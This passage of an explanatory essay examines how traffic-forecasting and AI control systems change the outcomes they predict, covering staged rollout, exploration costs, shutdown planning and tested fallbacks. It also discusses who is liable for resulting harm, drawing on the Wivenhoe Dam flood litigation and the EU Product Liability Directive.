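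Shadow mode is safe because the commands have no effect, but for the same reason it can't reveal a feedback loop. On road A from the earlier example, drivers see a forecast of 18.3 minutes and the trip takes 18.3 minutes. A new model running in shadow mode forecasts 16 minutes, so its error appears to be 2.3 minutes. If the operator published that forecast, more drivers would choose the road and the trip would take 20.2 minutes, an error of 4.2 minutes.

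A small live test can also mislead. When new software controls four of eleven cooling units, the other seven can compensate for its mistakes. A navigation app that tests a route on 1% of drivers will not fill the road, so the test can't show whether the route would become congested if the app sent everyone there. The operator should therefore set a condition for moving to each new stage and be ready to go back a stage, even if all the earlier ones went well.

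Rolling back has its own risks. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses when they removed new code from the servers where it was working. An operator should rehearse rollbacks and keep the old version with the settings and data it needs. Even then, the old model may fit badly because drivers have learned new routes since it last ran.

Retraining can also make forecasts unstable, as it did on road A, so it is safer to correct part of an error and let drivers respond before measuring again.

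### The cost of exploring

A control system that always chooses the action with the best predicted result collects little data about the alternatives. If a navigation system stopped recommending a road two years ago because of roadworks, it may never get the data showing that the road is now clear. Engineers deal with this through exploration, where the system deliberately tries some actions with worse predicted results.

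Zhan and colleagues trained their software on 15 to 20 months of past records instead of letting it experiment in the server rooms, because the data centre could not tolerate a breach of its safety limits. But the records covered a narrow range of settings because conventional controllers had produced them.

Exploration in a server room uses the operator's electricity, while exploration on a road uses drivers' time. Suppose a navigation company wants to know how long an unfamiliar route takes. The route is 2 minutes slower than the usual one, and trips on it vary by about 3 minutes. If the company sends 36 drivers along it, its estimate of the average trip time will typically be off by half a minute, and the drivers will lose 72 minutes in total. Halving that error takes four times as many drivers, 144, who will lose 288 minutes. The company and its future users benefit from the knowledge,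 but the burden falls on those 144 drivers and the people who live along the route.

A city might accept this if the company capped the delay for each driver, spread the detours among its users, avoided streets near schools and let people opt out. Google limited the burden on drivers in its ten-city experiment by diverting only trips that had a comparable alternative route.

Exploration is harder to justify where mistakes are more serious. A bank would have to lend to some applicants its model rejects to learn whether the model rejects too many people. Some would repay and benefit, but others would end up with debts they couldn't pay. The bank should tell these applicants how it chose them, because they can't judge that risk otherwise, and it should have someone independent approve the experiment.

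### Years: stopping a system that people rely on

Retraining won't help if a system has the wrong objective. Somebody has to change the objective or withdraw the system, which often takes years because companies, regulators and the public must first agree that there is a problem. By then, people and equipment have adapted to the system, so stopping it suddenly is also disruptive.

In a hypothetical small city, 1,000 commuters choose between road A and a second road that always takes 20 minutes. Before the city had a navigation service, the drivers knew both roads. About 750 took road A and 250 took the second road, so every trip lasted 20 minutes. The service now sends 667 drivers along road A and 333 along the second road, and the average trip takes 18.9 minutes. After a few years, most drivers simply follow its directions.

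One morning the service stops. The drivers remember only the main road, so all 1,000 take road A, and the trip lasts 25 minutes, 5 minutes longer than before the city had the service. As people rediscover the second road, trips should return to about 20 minutes. Losing the service therefore adds a lasting 1.1 minutes per trip, and the rest of the delay comes from stopping it suddenly. The 25-minute trips mostly measure how dependent the drivers have become, though the company might cite them as proof that the city needs its product.

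A gradual withdrawal would cause less disruption. If the service stopped for 200 randomly chosen drivers, about 67 would move from the second road to road A, where the trip would lengthen from 18.3 to 19.7 minutes. The company could then wait until those drivers had learned the alternatives before it withdrew the service from the next 200. If it didn't wait long enough, road A would still end up with 1,000 cars.

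Equipment can come to depend on an AI controller too. Phaidra says that conventional controllers take three to five minutes to respond to a sudden rise in heat, so data centres keep their cooling water colder than necessary as a precaution. Its AI responds in under ten seconds, which lets them use warmer water and save energy. But if the AI then stops, the conventional controllers take over without the cold water that used to protect the servers, so a fallback that worked when the AI was installed might now fail. In a planned shutdown, staff should cool the water before switching controllers.

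A shutdown plan therefore needs a fallback that the operator has recently tested at full load and under current conditions. For the city, the fallback might be road signs and a fixed set of recommended routes. The operator could test it in one district, first on a quiet day and then during rush hour.

The plan should normally be to withdraw the system gradually, but it should also include a faster procedure for emergencies. If an app is sending drivers towards a wildfire, the company must block those routes at once. It doesn't have to switch off directions for the rest of the city, which would cause a traffic jam during the fire. Similarly, staff at a plant may be able to bypass one faulty AI function and leave the others running. Engineers have to build in these partial stops beforehand.

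Somebody on every shift must have the authority to order a stop without first calling a manager or the supplier. That person will hesitate if the operator punishes stops that turn out to be unnecessary. When infrastructure owners contract with a supplier, CISA advises them to specify when they can disable AI features, to keep control of that decision, and to ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier. A city whose drivers all use one navigation service usually can't demand any of this, because it has no contract with the company.

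## Who is responsible when a prediction changes the outcome?

A forecast can lead to harm even if everyone involved acts reasonably. Suppose a crash blocks a highway at 8 a.m. A navigation app predicts a long delay and sends drivers down School Lane, where traffic rises from its usual 50 cars an hour to 300. A girl on her way to school steps out between two queueing cars. A driver coming the other way, within the speed limit, sees her too late and injures her.

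The developer of the forecasting model didn't decide how the app would use it. The navigation company chose short trips as the objective but didn't force anyone to take the lane. Each driver followed sensible advice and added one car to the queue that hid the girl.

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens explain why asking people to justify an outcome their prediction influenced may not work. The forecaster can say that she was only predicting, and the person who used her forecast can say that he was only preparing for what she predicted. Both treat the outcome as independent of their own work, which King and Mertens call a "process mistake". Neither is likely to notice the mistake if they work separately, as a police department and its software supplier do. An accuracy check won't prompt anyone to ask whether the prediction influenced the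 outcome, since the prediction may be correct, as when an app correctly predicts every driver's arrival time.

### Barriers, gaps and crumple zones

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop people from answering for harm done with computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, apply them to machine learning. All four could arise on School Lane:

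| Barrier | How it works | On School Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that nobody can trace the fault | The developer, the company, the drivers and the town each played a part |
| "Bugs" | People accept errors as an unavoidable feature of software | The company says that no forecast is perfect |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine, which can't bear moral blame | "The algorithm chose the route" |
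| Ownership without liability | Companies keep the rights to their software but disclaim the harm | The app's terms of service make drivers responsible for their routes |

Machine learning strengthens the second barrier. If a cancer detector is 94% accurate, as its developer promised, the developer can present each missed tumour as part of the expected 6% error rate. Cooper and colleagues reply that people chose to accept that rate. They want permanent institutions that settle who must answer, for what, to whom and in what circumstances. They also favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm, who would have to pay for it even without proof of fault.

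Their account works best when somebody is at fault and the barriers hide who it is. On School Lane, complete records might show no faulty act. Strict liability would still compensate the girl, but the company and the town would each say the other was better placed to prevent the accident.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because people can fairly be blamed only for what they can control, and nobody fully controls a machine whose behaviour depends on what it learns in use. But a company that chooses to release software it can't predict can answer for that choice, much as the owner of a dangerous animal answers for a bite she didn't expect. Matthias's defenders could fairly say that a careless release doesn't justify blame for everything that follows, but that is no reason to leave the victim without compensation. The gap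 is also small on School Lane, because the company knows from experience that many drivers follow its detours.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite error, blaming the nearest human even though they had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argues that blaming the pilots overlooks how automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

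The driver who hit the girl on School Lane is most likely to take the blame. The weakness of Elish's idea is that the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. If the driver had been reading her phone, the company's objective would not excuse her. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the person had enough information, time, training and authority to act differently.

### Five rules for one accident

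These accounts explain how responsibility gets lost or misplaced, but they don't say who should have it. Five rules are plausible, and they give different answers:

| Who is responsible? | On School Lane | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the objective | The navigation company, which gave schools no weight | A company can keep a supplier's default and say that it chose nothing |
| Whoever could foresee people's response | The company, and perhaps the town if this has happened before | Nobody may answer for the first accident |
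| Whoever benefits | The company and the drivers who saved time | The girl's parents may use the app too |
| Whoever can measure the effect | The company, which holds the trip records | An operator can escape by not collecting data |
| Whoever has public authority over the shared resource | The road authority | It may have no power over the app |

Small changes to the case show how the rules differ. If the app has never sent traffic down School Lane before, the company can argue that it didn't foresee the danger. A letter from the school the previous month would defeat that argument but wouldn't change the company's control over the objective. If volunteers run the app and earn nothing, the benefit rule assigns responsibility mainly to the drivers. If three companies each send 80 cars, none of them can see the total, so the town may be the only party able to measure it.

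The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people's reactions to being classified are too unpredictable for scientists to be responsible for them. Van Basshuysen sides with Marion Godman and Caterina Marchionni, who consider this exaggerated and want scientists to anticipate harmful reactions and prevent them where possible. Van Basshuysen separates responsibility for a prediction from responsibility for its influence, which also depends on its audience. A forecaster has little control over that audience, so universities, journals, the press and political institutions should share responsibility for the prediction's influence. But a forecaster who exaggerates her certainty to attract attention is partly responsible for the influence she gains.

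On this view, the developer is responsible for a badly built model, and the navigation company is responsible for the effects of millions of people using the app, because it built up that audience.

Choosing among the five rules is easier after separating the duties to prevent harm, to pay for it and to decide how much risk is acceptable. Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish accountability (answering for harm) from liability (compensating the victim). The company controls the objective and holds the trip records, so it should have the main duty to keep its detours away from the school at 8 a.m. It also profits from the app and can insure itself, which is a good reason to make it pay for harm. Only a public authority should decide how much traffic School Lane should carry, and a town that ignored repeated warnings would share the blame.

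### Proving what would have happened

To win compensation, the girl's family would usually have to prove that the accident would not have happened without the company's detour. Civil courts generally require a probability of more than 50%. The family has to estimate what would have happened on School Lane that morning without the app, because nobody could observe it.

Suppose that before the app existed, traffic counters recorded 100 cars in the same hour after a similar crash. The app then accounts for about 200 of the 300 cars. If every car adds equally to the danger, the chance that the app caused the injury is two thirds, which is enough. If the app had added only 80 cars, for a total of 180, the chance would be 44% and the family would lose. Every other family in the same position would lose too, although the app caused nearly half of these injuries.

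The company's records would show whether the driver was following its directions, but she might have taken the lane without them. Removing any one car from the queue would probably have left the girl just as hidden, so each driver in it can truthfully say that his car made no difference, but the company can't say that about all 200 cars together.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the usual test when it would defeat every claim. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, to recover damages from its makers in proportion to each company's market share, because the women couldn't prove which company had made the pills. A court could divide liability among several navigation apps in a similar way, but it would need to know how many cars each app had sent.

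### The Wivenhoe Dam floods

Australian courts faced these problems after the Brisbane River flooded thousands of homes and businesses in January 2011. Four engineers controlled the releases from Wivenhoe Dam upstream, using software that turned readings from more than 100 rain and river stations into forecasts. Because the engineers made the decisions, the case concerns professional judgement rather than automated control.

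A manual required the engineers to choose a strategy based on the forecast peak level of the lake behind the dam. If the forecast peak was below 68.5 metres, their first priority was to keep rural bridges open. From 68.5 to 74 metres, it was to prevent flooding in the city, and above 74 metres, to stop the dam from failing. A sports shop, Rodriguez & Sons, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses, arguing that the engineers should have released water before the heaviest rain to make room in the lake.

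In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the dam's engineers owed a duty of care because they had significant control over the river's flow and the people downstream were vulnerable. It described their failures to follow the manual as systemic rather than as mistakes made in the heat of the moment. The engineers' employers were legally responsible for them, which is how the law can prevent a "moral crumple zone", where human operators take the blame for a wider system's failure. The judge later assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, the public body that owned the dam, 30% to its contractor SunWater and 20% to the state of Queensland.

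The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) explains how the shop's experts, to prove causation, simulated how careful engineers would have run the dam and modelled the resulting floods. The river peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres a second at Moggill, just upstream of the city. In two of the simulations, careful operation kept the peak to about 8,300. The owner of a house that floods at 9,000 could therefore blame the engineers, but the owner of one that floods at 7,000 could not, because it would have flooded anyway. Even if the dam had released nothing, other rivers would have produced a peak of about 5,800.

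Seqwater objected that the trial judge had found several separate breaches of duty. Suppose there were seven, and each added 300 cubic metres a second to the peak of 8,300 that careful operation would have produced. A house that floods at 8,600 would have flooded after any one of them, so its owner couldn't prove that all seven were necessary. The NSW Court of Appeal refused to divide up the decisions this way, because the engineers had worked together on a single course of conduct. The same reasoning would apply to a navigation company whose 200 directions come from one system, but not to three rival apps that happen to send drivers into the same lane.

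Seqwater nevertheless won its appeal, partly because of a question about whether the engineers should have counted the water they were planning to release when they forecast the lake's peak level. The trial judge said they should not, because the forecast would then depend on the decision it was supposed to guide. Suppose one engineer plans small releases and forecasts a peak of 69 metres. Under the manual, she must then protect the city, and she may release more. A colleague who plans large releases and forecasts 68.3 metres must instead protect the bridges, which may rule out the releases he had planned.

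The NSW Court of Appeal accepted that this was circular but saw nothing wrong with it, since the engineers repeated the forecast throughout the flood. It gave the example of a lake at 68 metres, with 500 cubic metres a second flowing both in and out for four days. The level would not change, but a forecast that ignored the releases would still exceed 68.5 metres, and the engineers would have to protect a city that was in no danger. The court's reading gives a better forecast of the lake, but the trial judge's makes it easier to check whether two engineers facing the same flood chose the same strategy. The court rejected the trial judge's reading, and most of the findings of negligence failed because the experts' simulations relied on it.

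The court also applied a more lenient standard from section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, under which a public authority is liable only for conduct "so unreasonable that no public or other authority" could properly consider it reasonable. Seqwater engineer Terry Malone accepted at trial that by 11 a.m. on 9 January the only reasonable decision was to release more water. The court still found no breach under this standard, because Malone had followed the strategy set by the senior engineer, whom SunWater employed. The engineers' teamwork made it easier to prove causation but harder to prove that Seqwater was at fault.

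SunWater and the state had settled for A$440 million before the appeal, according to Lawyerly. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022, and the settlement remained in place, according to *Wivenhoe Dam*, a page by Omni Bridgeway, which funded the claim. The victims therefore received compensation from the two defendants with the smaller shares of liability and nothing from the dam's owner, as The New Daily reported in *Queensland flood victims lose High Court fight* (2022).

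The legal journal Hearsay calls section 36 a powerful tool for Queensland's state and local authorities. The section weakens the rule that makes a public authority responsible for a shared resource. The case for such protection is that an authority has to weigh harm to bridges against harm to houses, and might otherwise avoid difficult decisions. But if a private company ran the same dam with the same software, its victims could win in court by proving ordinary carelessness.

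### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A victim in the EU may not need to prove carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs in the cloud. It also covers digital services that a product needs to work, and its preamble gives the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example.

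The girl could claim against the navigation company although she never used the app. She would have to show that the app lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused her injury. In deciding whether the app was defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The company can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared later if it came from software or updates under the company's control. Another person's contribution to the accident, such as careless driving, doesn't reduce what the company owes her.

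The directive also helps the girl prove her case. Once she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can then try to disprove it. These rules could get her the app's trip records and spare her from reconstructing its model.

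The claimant's hardest task would be to prove a defect. An app that sends drivers onto a lane closed to traffic is clearly defective. One that finds a fast, legal route past a school has done what its designers intended, and a court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect more. A forecast published as text or a table may fall outside the directive, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. This distinction is awkward because drivers may take the same lane whether an app directs them there or they read on a website that the highway is blocked.

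The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely economic loss or discrimination. Residents who lose sleep or see their house prices fall because of diverted traffic would usually have no claim, and neither would drivers who lose time. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. So Rodriguez & Sons could not have used such a law to recover the cost of its flooded shop, even if defective software had run Wivenhoe Dam.

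The directive is also aimed at manufacturers. A city that buys traffic software and sets it to favour commuters over a school is not normally a manufacturer, so anyone harmed by that choice would have to rely on national law and usually prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act's duties on operators don't give victims a right to compensation.

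Mondaq describes a similar choice of defendants in the United States when AI contributes to a power plant's failure. A victim might sue the supplier for a defective algorithm or the power company for poor testing and oversight. If the AI controls safety-critical systems, the victim might also argue that the activity is abnormally dangerous, which would allow strict liability. Standard insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI, so a company that loses such a case might have to pay the damages itself.

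### Does steering create a stronger duty?

Suppose the navigation company deliberately uses School Lane to shorten queues on the highway. One view is that it then owes the girl more than a company that never thought about the lane. It chose where the cars would go, so it can't say it was only forecasting traffic. It also knows roughly how many drivers will follow its directions, and could have left the lane out of its plan at 8 a.m.

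This argument is stronger when the operator deceives drivers, as with the false forecast for road A. A driver who thinks the forecast is honest has no reason to ask what the operator wants or whom its plan puts at risk.

The opposing view is that the girl's injury is the same whatever the company intended. Suppose one company plans its detours and sends 100 cars an hour past the school, while another offers each driver the fastest route and sends 300. If the law imposed a stronger duty on only the first company, it would penalise that company for considering its effect on traffic and give others a reason not to study their own. Companies might also stop steering traffic away from schools.

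Van Basshuysen's argument supports this second view. He thinks the problem is influence that a forecast's quality doesn't justify, and his main example involves no deliberate steering. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of national income had shrinking economies. Governments cited the finding to justify spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error and flaws in the method. If the finding did influence those cuts, people may have lost services because of a mistake.

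The second view is more convincing on physical safety. An operator that can see from its own records that it is filling a school street with traffic should have to act, whether or not it planned to send traffic there. Intention should matter more for the separate duties to steer traffic openly and with a mandate. If an operator keeps its plan secret and someone is hurt, a court would have good reason to treat the secrecy as a separate wrong.
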